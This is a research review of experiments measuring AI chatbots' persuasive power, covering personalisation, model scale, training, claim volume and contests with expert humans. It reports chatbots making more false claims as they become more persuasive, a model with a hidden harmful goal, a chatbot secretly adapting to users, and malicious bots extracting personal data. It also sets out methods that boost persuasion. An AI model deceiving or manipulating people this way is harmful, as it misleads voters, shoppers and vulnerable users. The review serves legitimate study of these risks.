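The best-known comparison between chatbots and political ads draws on separate studies, because the chatbot experiment included no ads. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes this as roughly four times the effect of ads tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections.

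That ratio implies that an ad moves people by about 1 point. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck estimated the effect in 2016 at 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 1.25 points out of 100, which would make the ratio 3.1. Even with an accurate figure for ads, the comparison would still depend on several assumptions.

The comparison assumes similar audiences, but the 3.9 points apply to people who initially opposed the candidate, whereas the ad estimate covers all viewers. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the chatbots had smaller effects on people who already supported the candidate. The result also depends on the candidate. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by only 1.51 points, or 1.2 times the 2016 ad estimate.

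The comparison also depends on the elections being equally easy to influence. When Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 percentage points. If changing the country can multiply the effect by about 2.5, differences between elections could explain much of a fourfold ratio between studies.

The length of exposure also differs. The conversations lasted about six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), whereas campaign ads typically run for 30 or 60 seconds. The fourfold figure compares one conversation with one ad, so it would probably shrink if the chatbot were compared with six minutes of campaign videos, although repeated ads may add less each time.

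Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the experiment measured open persuasion. The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts but still made some inaccurate claims, more often when supporting right-wing candidates. Some of the effect may therefore have come from false information.

Chen and colleagues avoided comparing across studies by testing chatbots and real campaign ads in the same study. In their second experiment, 5,267 people answered questions about immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage. Within each topic, the researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo, a 30- to 60-second ad, or a conversation with the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ads and the chatbot increased the share of people supporting the promoted position by almost the same amount. On the original five-point scale, the ads did slightly better, by 0.059 points (p = 0.018).

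The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Chen and colleagues tested policies, while Lin and colleagues tested candidates. Their conversations were also brief, with the typical participant writing 89 words in four messages. A direct test on similar people is better evidence of whether chatbots outperform ads than a ratio between separate studies. However, its result applies to the models and ads tested, and a newer model might do better. Everyone assigned to a topic also saw the same ads, so this experiment did not test targeting either.

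### The missing test against targeted advertising

We found no experiment that compares conversational AI with profile-targeted advertisements on the same behaviour. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It compared generic messages with AI-written messages customised to the reader and with interactive conversations. Neither customisation nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. But the study measured political attitudes rather than behaviour, and AI wrote the messages, so it provides little evidence of how an ordinary advertising system would compare.

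*ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* compares real purchases at 973 online shops by the source of the visit, but without random assignment. In the main six-month dataset, the odds of a purchase were 53% lower for visits from paid social media ads, which typically rely on profiling, than for visits from ChatGPT. Revenue averaged about $0.43 per visit from the ads and $1.47 per visit from ChatGPT. The ads still brought in about 24 times as much total revenue because they produced far more visits.

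The higher purchase rate does not show that ChatGPT is more persuasive. ChatGPT provided the links when users said they were interested in buying something, whereas a social media ad can reach someone who was not thinking of shopping. The links were also unpaid, so the data do not cover chatbots that a sponsor has instructed to sell. The shops' records credit each sale to the last link the customer clicked, which may understate the influence of ads that introduced the product earlier. Visits from unpaid search results had 13% higher odds of a purchase than visits from ChatGPT, which also suggests that purchases depend heavily on what people want when they arrive.

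A researcher could adapt the book experiment to make the missing comparison. The researcher would collect a profile from every participant, then randomly assign each person to one of four groups: an ad matched to their profile, a standard ad, a chatbot that tries to persuade them without access to their profile, or no promotion. Everyone would then choose from the same books. The matched ad and the chatbot would promote the same title, and the people preparing them would have equal time to test and improve them.

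Such a study would need far more people than the original. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two equal groups, a common approximation is:

People per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

If p, the share of people who would choose the book without promotion, is 20%, detecting a 10-point effect takes about 256 people per group, and a 2-point effect takes 6,400. Salvi and colleagues planned for effects of about 10 points and recruited around 400 people per group, which was more than enough to detect the persuading chatbot's effect. With groups of that size, an ad that made 2 points more people choose the book would usually be indistinguishable from one that had no effect. The ratio between the chatbot's effect and the ad's would then be as unstable as the figure of 17.

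## Separating the effect of personal data from the effect of conversation

A chatbot may sell more than an advertisement because it has more information about the customer or because it can talk with her. Restricting companies' access to personal data would weaken the chatbot only in the first case. Experiments that vary the personal data given to a language model have mostly found that the data add little to an already persuasive message or conversation. However, most of these experiments supplied facts such as age and party affiliation, which reveal much less than what people tell chatbots over months of use.

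### Four conditions and an interaction term

To separate the two explanations, a researcher can randomly assign people to a single message or a conversation, each produced with or without data about the person. Suppose the following shares of shoppers choose a sponsored novel:

| | Without personal data | With personal data | Effect of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 20% | 25% | 5 pp |
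| Conversation | 40% | 47% | 7 pp |
| Effect of conversation | 20 pp | 22 pp | |

A publisher who compared only the personalised chatbot with the generic message would find a gap of 27 percentage points and might credit its customer data. In fact, 20 points come from conversation alone, 5 from the data alone and 2 from combining them. Those last 2 points are the interaction term, which is the effect of the data in conversations minus their effect in messages:

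Interaction = (47 − 40) − (25 − 20) = 2

A positive interaction means that personal data increase the effect of a chatbot more than that of a single message, perhaps because the chatbot can bring up a known interest at the right moment. If the interaction is zero, the data add the same amount to both effects. A negative interaction suggests that conversation partly replaces the profile, since a chatbot can ask the user for the information.

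Whether there is an interaction can depend on the unit of measurement. In this example the data multiply the odds of choosing the novel by 1.33 in both formats, so an analyst using odds ratios would report no interaction. Interactions are also hard to detect. Detecting one as large as the data's average effect takes about four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many.

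Argyle and colleagues came closest to this design, in two experiments with 3,681 Americans on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 produced a generic message, a message based on the participant's survey answers, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing. The researchers expected persuasion to increase in that order, but all four moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear differences between them. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points.

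The researchers did not test the same conversation with and without a profile, so they cannot estimate the interaction between personal data and conversation. They also checked that GPT-4's core arguments were much the same in every condition. This isolates the effect of how the model presented its case, but if tailoring works mainly by choosing different arguments for different people, the experiments would have missed much of its effect.

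### Tailoring a single message

Two papers from 2024 report evidence that tailored messages are more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's personality traits, political orientation, moral values, or tendency to focus on gains or on avoiding losses. Across seven sub-studies in marketing, politics and health, they found that these messages could shape attitudes and intended behaviour. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that political ads were more persuasive when they suited people's personalities, and examined whether AI could produce such ads automatically. They describe the combination of personality targeting and automatic production as a potential "manipulation machine" that needs no human input.

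Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no such advantage. Their software inserted participants' own demographic and political details into GPT-4's instructions, and the model immediately wrote each person a message of about 200 words on one of four policy issues. A second group received messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the wrong details, a third received a generic "best message" that used no personal data, and a control group provided the baseline. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

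| Issue | Wrong data | Correct data | No data | Correct minus wrong | Correct minus none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.03 | 8.02 | 6.37 | −0.01 | 1.65 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.21 | 7.29 | 11.94 | 3.08 | −4.65* |
| Support for NATO | 0.96 | 5.62 | 8.37 | 4.66* | −2.75* |
| Renewable energy | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.27 | −0.66 |
| Weighted average | 3.12 | 4.83 | 6.20 | 1.71 | −1.37 |

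The NATO results show that the choice of comparison message can reverse a conclusion about tailoring. GPT-4's correctly tailored messages were almost six times as persuasive as messages tailored to the wrong person, but a third less persuasive than the generic message. Both differences are statistically significant.

Studies of psychological matching typically compare matched with mismatched messages. Like the 2017 Facebook campaigns, they therefore do not show whether using personal data works better than sending everyone the best message.

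A poorly fitting message may do worse than a generic one. In both donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals with false personalisation raised less than generic appeals. Appeals with correct personalisation raised more than generic ones in only one of the experiments. If a mismatch puts people off, comparing matched with mismatched messages overstates the benefit of personal data, because the difference includes the harm done by the mismatch.

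The studies also differ in the outcomes they measured and the data they used. Matz and Teeny's team measured how persuasive people found the messages and what they intended to do, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts compared people's opinions with those of a control group. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes, and cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations. Psychological traits may also be more useful than demographic details for writing persuasive messages.

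### How much the null result rules out

The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −3.6 to 0.9 percentage points for the effect of correct tailoring relative to the generic message. Personal data of this kind, used in this way, therefore probably added less than 1 point on average. Each additional attribute changed the effect by 0.13 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and messages based on all nine attributes did no better than messages based on one.

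Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best arguments on these issues may be the ones that appeal to everybody. GPT-4 may have represented particular groups' beliefs inaccurately, and so tailored its messages to the wrong opinions. Or it may have represented each group's most common view accurately but not the variety within the group, and so written to a stereotype. Only the first explanation implies that the same data would not make a better model's messages more persuasive.

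Some evidence suggests that the tailoring was weak. Participants who read a correctly tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who read the generic one to say it would suit someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree with their critics that the experiment does not show AI personalisation to be ineffective. They had tested one model with one set of instructions, and thought later work might find gains.

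### What GPT-4 did with six facts about its opponent

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the most cited evidence that personal data make chatbots more persuasive. In this experiment, 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The experiment randomised which side each participant argued, whether the opponent was GPT-4 or another participant, and whether the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate, which lasted about ten minutes.

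This is a two-by-two design, but it crosses personal data with the type of opponent, and every condition is a conversation. The figures below give the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent, relative to a human opponent who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Without personal data | With personal data | Effect of the data (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
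| GPT-4 | 1.22 | 1.81 | 1.49 |

The headline result, an 81.2% increase in the odds, compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effect of changing the opponent with the effect of adding the data. Comparing the two GPT-4 conditions isolates the effect of the data, which is a 48.7% increase in the odds.

The original article reported this smaller increase as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explained that they had made a calculation error. The correct value is p = 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. They now write that they "cannot conclusively establish" from this comparison that personalisation gives GPT-4 an additional advantage. Each combination of opponent and data had only 150 debates, too few to rule out a large benefit.

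Other researchers have misread the 81.2% figure. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published a month after the correction, cites it as the gain over "a persuader operating without personalization data" and describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive. It omits that the persuader also changed, from a human to GPT-4.

The corrected article still concludes that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. This claim depends on the interaction, a ratio of odds ratios: 1.49 ÷ 0.84 = 1.8, where 1 would mean no interaction. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of about 1.0 to 3.1, so the evidence is borderline. The absolute effect was also modest, with GPT-4 with personal data moving opinion 0.36 points further on the five-point scale than a human opponent without data.

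### Larger tests of personalised conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had far more participants. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute, their three experiments covered 19 models and 707 political positions, and about 77,000 people took part. The researchers gave the models personal data in three ways:

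- **In the instructions.** The model received the participant's details with its instructions and could use them in its replies.
- **In further training.** The researchers trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which included details about the person the model was talking to.
- **In choosing replies.** A separate "reward model" scored possible replies by how persuasive they were likely to be. In a random half of conversations, it could also see the participant's details.

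For the two methods that involved training, the details included the participant's initial opinion, their written reasons for it, and their age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. Someone's reasons for a view should be much more useful to a persuader than their age. Even so, personalisation had a small effect compared with the other factors the researchers varied, as Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Tailored to you*.

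The PUPPET experiment by Shen and colleagues tested the effect of personal data in everyday advice rather than political argument. Before talking to GPT-4o, participants filled in a questionnaire about their demographics, values and personality. The model could see their answers in half of the conditions. When it had a harmful hidden goal, it moved participants' beliefs by 9.7 points out of 100 when it could not see the answers and 10.4 points when it could.

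That difference of 0.7 points is small, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.9 to 5.3. The experiment therefore does not rule out that a profile makes a harmful chatbot 50% more persuasive. Shen and colleagues suggest that current models already write so persuasively in context that a profile adds little for the average person, and that the average may hide differences between individuals.

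The profiles also did little to help predict how far each person's belief would change. Of the four language models that made this prediction, only one clearly did better with the profile, its correlation rising from 0.38 to 0.42. However, a profile that is poor at predicting who will change their mind might still help in choosing which argument to use on them.

### A chatbot can build its own profile

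A chatbot without a profile still gets information about the user from the conversation. A shopper's request for something cheerful to read in hospital is more useful for choosing a recommendation than her age and education. PUPPET's participants chose their own practical question to discuss, so even the "generic" chatbot had some information about their situation. An experiment that adds a profile therefore measures its value on top of whatever the user reveals in conversation, which could explain why the added value is often small.

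The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) covers dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants and reports that AI models can infer hidden personal facts. As with predictions from Facebook Likes, accurate inference does not by itself show that a system can use those facts to change what someone does.

A chatbot can also try to obtain information. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen, a researcher at the institute, describes experiments in which 16,000 people played games of deception with an unidentified partner. The players had an incentive to withhold information if that partner was an AI. Gausen calls the AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets. Revealing a secret in a game does little harm, though, so people may guard their medical history or debts more carefully. *Malicious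 LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, by Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, studies the more direct threat of chatbots deliberately designed to collect personal details.

Researchers could measure how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes by using what users reveal if they compared an ordinary chatbot with one that must choose its main arguments before the user writes anything. Both would hold conversations of the same length, and neither would have a profile of the user. If the ordinary chatbot persuaded more people, the difference would show how much adapting to their messages helped. Part of that gain would come from answering objections, which does not require knowing anything else about the person.

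### Personalisation over five days

People might respond differently to a chatbot that uses their past conversations than to one that uses their answers to a questionnaire. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues tested both at Google DeepMind. Participants talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days about topics in their relationships, such as setting boundaries. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations. Another group's received a description of the participant based on a long questionnaire about their life, interests and psychology. The control group's chatbot had no personal information. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five sessions and passed an attention check.

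Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but it had little effect on most outcomes. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent as the days passed, whether or not it had any information about them. Personalisation did not make them regret sharing information, find the chatbot more creepy, or accept more of the impossible suggestions in a task about new uses for household objects. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions than the control group (0.17 standard deviations), but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests.

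On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the questionnaire. But the memory group's chatbot had no data about its users yet, only instructions on how to personalise its replies, so its effect must have come from those instructions or from chance. Researchers can isolate the effect of personal data by giving every chatbot the same instructions and changing only the facts it receives, for instance by giving the control group's chatbot irrelevant ones.

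By the fifth day, the questionnaire group had closed about half of its initial gap. Personalisation that puts people off at first may therefore become more acceptable with use, so a single session could underestimate its long-term effect.

Memory may also help a chatbot obtain more data. Participants disclosed more about themselves each day, and disclosures rose faster in the memory group. Over the whole study, that group averaged 3.34 disclosures and the control group 3.04, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction (p = 0.052). The memory group did not report more intimate conversations, so people may not realise they are sharing more, and a company that relied on users' own reports would miss the increase.

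Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of at least 0.30 standard deviations, so it could have missed effects of the size that many persuasion experiments find. The chatbots also had no hidden goal. The study measured whether people became more receptive to advice, not whether a chatbot could exploit what it knew about them.

A month-long trial led by Hannah Rose Kirk, with about 3,500 people, also varied whether a chatbot could see earlier conversations. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues recount that access to this history had no detectable effect on how much people liked the chatbot or on their social and emotional health, but made them more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool. That could matter for persuasion if people trust a friend's advice more, but the trial did not test persuasion.

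### Memory, inferred traits and vulnerabilities

These experiments cover a narrow range of personal data. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly used personalisation. Most later experiments have used facts that participants typed into a form. In *Tailored to you*, the researchers told the chatbot not to speculate beyond those facts, so the study does not show what happens when a model acts on its own inferences.

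Five days of summaries are also a poor substitute for a regular user's history. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, describe ChatGPT logs as accumulating over months and routinely touching on health, work, family and belief. Companies often remove names and other identifiers before sharing such logs or preparing them for advertising, but the remaining text can still reveal a great deal about a person. An experiment with real histories of this length would test memory much better than any described above.

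A company may be able to get personal data without the user disclosing anything. For *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that compiled dossiers on consenting volunteers from publicly searchable sources. It matched professional investigators on intrusive questions about family, relationships and location at an eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate and typically estimated that each would have taken a person 30 hours to compile. In a few cases the agent found evidence of affairs or hidden relatives. The researchers did not test whether a chatbot with such a dossier would be more persuasive. Bodily signals are another little-tested source of data, and *Sensed but Not Told* studies a chatbot that secretly adapts to them.

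The most important gap in measuring manipulation is the effect of knowing a person's vulnerabilities. Knowing someone's age may help a chatbot choose a relevant argument, but knowing that she is lonely, in debt or addicted to gambling could help it exploit her. An effect confined to a small vulnerable group would barely show in an average across everyone, as with the chatbots that singled out a few simulated therapy users.

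Researchers would have to recruit people with a particular vulnerability and study a harmless decision. They could, for example, recruit people who describe themselves as impulsive shoppers and ask them to choose between two equally priced mugs. A chatbot would promote one mug after learning either about the person's impulsive shopping or about something irrelevant, such as their favourite colour. Comparing the two groups' choices would show whether knowledge of the vulnerability made the chatbot more persuasive. The transcripts would show whether it had used that knowledge manipulatively, for instance by inventing a deadline.

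## Whether the effect is growing, and what drives it

Developers have already replaced most of the models tested in the experiments described so far. Newer models seem to be more persuasive, although only a few studies have tested old and new ones under the same conditions. Those studies suggest that how developers train and instruct a model affects its persuasiveness at least as much as its size does.

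### Holding everything but the model fixed

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that any claim from a randomized trial state the population, the AI condition, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. To measure a trend, researchers have to change the AI condition and keep the rest the same. The simplest way is to randomly assign people from one pool to the old model, the new model or a control group, and use the same topics, instructions and questions for all three.

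Results from separate studies rarely meet this standard. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and real campaign ads were about equally persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports a similar experiment, run in August 2025 with four newer models. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and a video ad raised it by 13.5. The new experiment did not include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chatbots' larger advantage over ads may reflect differences in the participants or the conversations as well as better models.

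A model that appears in both rounds can serve as an anchor. Chen, Kalla and Le ran a second experiment in November 2025 with three newer models and one they had already tested, Grok 4. The table shows how far each chatbot moved opinion on the minimum wage, in percentage points:

| Developer | August 2025 | November 2025 | Lead over Grok 4, August | Lead over Grok 4, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
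| Anthropic | 15.9 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 16.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Google | 14.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 13.6 (Gemini 3) | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | 11.7 (GPT-4.1) | 14.5 (GPT-5) | −1.0 | 3.8 |
| xAI | 12.7 (Grok 4) | 10.7 (Grok 4) | 0 | 0 |

Between August and November, Grok 4's effect fell by 2 points on the minimum wage, and from 18.8 to 12.0 points on immigration. The design also changed between these rounds. In August the chatbots argued for the same position with everyone, while in November they argued against each person's existing view. Someone who looked only at Google's row would conclude that its models had become slightly less persuasive.

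The three models from other developers all gained relative to Grok 4, by between 1.5 and 4.8 points. This is only weak evidence that the effect is growing, because each gain has a margin of error of roughly 5 points and the calculation assumes that the new design reduced every model's effect equally.

### What pooled studies show about the trend

Researchers can also look for a trend by pooling published studies. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel did this in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, which covers seven studies comparing AI with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants in total and used models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than the humans (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). This means AI and people were about equally persuasive, not that AI had no effect.

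When the researchers added the studies one at a time in date order, the average moved from slightly favouring humans to roughly zero. They warn that better models may not be the reason for the shift, because the later studies were more likely to use conversations instead of single messages.

With so few studies, statistical adjustment does not solve the problem. After adjusting for format and subject, Hölbling and colleagues found that GPT-3 models were 0.22 standard deviations more persuasive than GPT-4 models. Overfitting is a more likely explanation than a real decline in persuasiveness, because the analysis fitted five adjustments to only twelve estimates, and OpenAI's models improved at almost everything else. The researchers also caution that the analysis may be overfitted.

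### Bigger models and single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared language models of different sizes on the same task. In April and May 2024, 25,982 Americans read either a message of 150 to 250 words on one of ten policy issues or no message. Human researchers wrote some of the messages, and 24 language models wrote the rest. The models ranged from 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to an assumed 300 billion for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose real sizes are secret. The researchers gave all the openly available models the same extra training in following instructions, so that differences between them would mostly reflect size.

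A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. The effect grew with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters:

Change in effect = 1.26 × ln(new size ÷ old size)

A tenfold increase in size therefore adds 2.9 points (1.26 × 2.30). Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds that much with 63 billion more parameters, but adding the next 2.9 points would take another 630 billion. In direct comparisons, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

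The formula still predicts 2.9 more points for a model ten times larger than the largest one tested. A curve that flattens out fitted the data somewhat better and predicts a gain of less than 1 point. The two curves had similar errors (1.40 and 1.47) when the researchers used them to predict results for models left out of the fit. The forecast therefore depends partly on which curve is used, and the data do not clearly favour either.

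One possible reason for the flattening is that small models often failed at the basic task. Their messages were more likely to contain garbled sentences, wander off the topic or argue for the wrong side. The largest models already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance, so they had no room to improve on either. A conversation demands more of a model than a short message does, so better models may have a larger advantage in conversations.

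### Training and instructions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested this with British adults, who talked to a model for about nine minutes on average. The table lists what the researchers changed, how many percentage points it added, and the baseline effect it added to:

| Change | Gain | Baseline effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 | 6.1 |
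| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 | 8.3 |
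| Personal data | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are the clearest example of growth over time. The researchers believe they are the same size and differ only in post-training, when a developer shapes a finished model's behaviour. OpenAI's changes over seven months added more than the 3.2 points the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI has not published the details of those changes, so it is unclear which of them made the model more persuasive.

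Larger models are not always more persuasive. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are both thought to be much larger than GPT-4o, yet both were less persuasive than its March 2025 version. Among models whose developers used their own post-training methods, the estimated gain in persuasiveness from a tenfold increase in computation was only 0.3 points (95% interval −1.2 to 1.9).

The researchers also trained models to persuade. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference. Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve replies at each turn worked better. It raised the effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources can therefore make a model about as persuasive as a leading company's model from the year before. Commercial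 models gained less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

### More claims, and more false ones

Instructing the AI to supply facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies in the study, ahead of storytelling, appeals to moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out a person's own experiences. The researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations to investigate why. Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 percentage points per additional claim. Across all the conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect.

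Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate according to an automated fact-checker that the researchers had validated against professionals. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version's accuracy was also 12.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. Choosing the most persuasive replies reduced the accuracy of open models by 2.2 points.

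The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, about 1.7 times the 9.4 points for the average condition. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate, while the average condition made 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, or roughly seven times as many.

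These false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand suspects, AIhub reports, that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, however, a rule against false claims seemed to weaken the case for a conspiracy. The difference may be that there are plenty of true facts to support each side of a policy debate but few to support a false conspiracy theory.

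To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the false claims at random while keeping the total number of claims the same.

### A contest with experts

If the volume of information drives persuasion, AI should have an advantage over even very skilled people because it can write faster. Researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people.

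In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model, and then rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to supply information. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

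Every group of human persuaders except the randomly chosen laypeople had a strong incentive, as they competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople were the best performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also helped choose the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

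| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

AI also converted more opponents. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

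The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI's 4.1-point lead over coached debaters comes from an analysis that treats each experiment separately. The comparable lead before coaching is 6.0 points, not the 4.6 in the table.

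### What happened when the AI had to slow down

In the second experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI models to the debaters' pace. The unrestricted models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the restricted models averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds. The restricted models' effect fell by 4.2 points, and the difference between their effect and that of the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

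The restricted models had the same knowledge as the unrestricted ones, so the loss must come from the limits on their messages. The researchers imposed both limits together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of speed. Participants' ratings suggest that the limits mainly reduced how much information the AI conveyed. Ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of feeling understood fell by about 7. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

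Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no reliable difference between AI and people. But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Judging by the published figures, coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the restricted AI, yet were just as persuasive. They may have chosen better claims or made better use of each one.

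The total number of claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A survey that asks people whether a chatbot deceived them would therefore miss most factual deception.

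Long, rapid messages might also impair people's reasoning by leaving them too little time to think of objections. The researchers note that opinions formed with little scrutiny tend to fade faster, and they checked for this in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the people who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did, which does not support the idea that it bypassed people's judgement. This is only indirect evidence, since a false claim that someone has carefully considered can also last.

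### Three times as much in donations

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for this charity from 2016 to 2023. Compared with a control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

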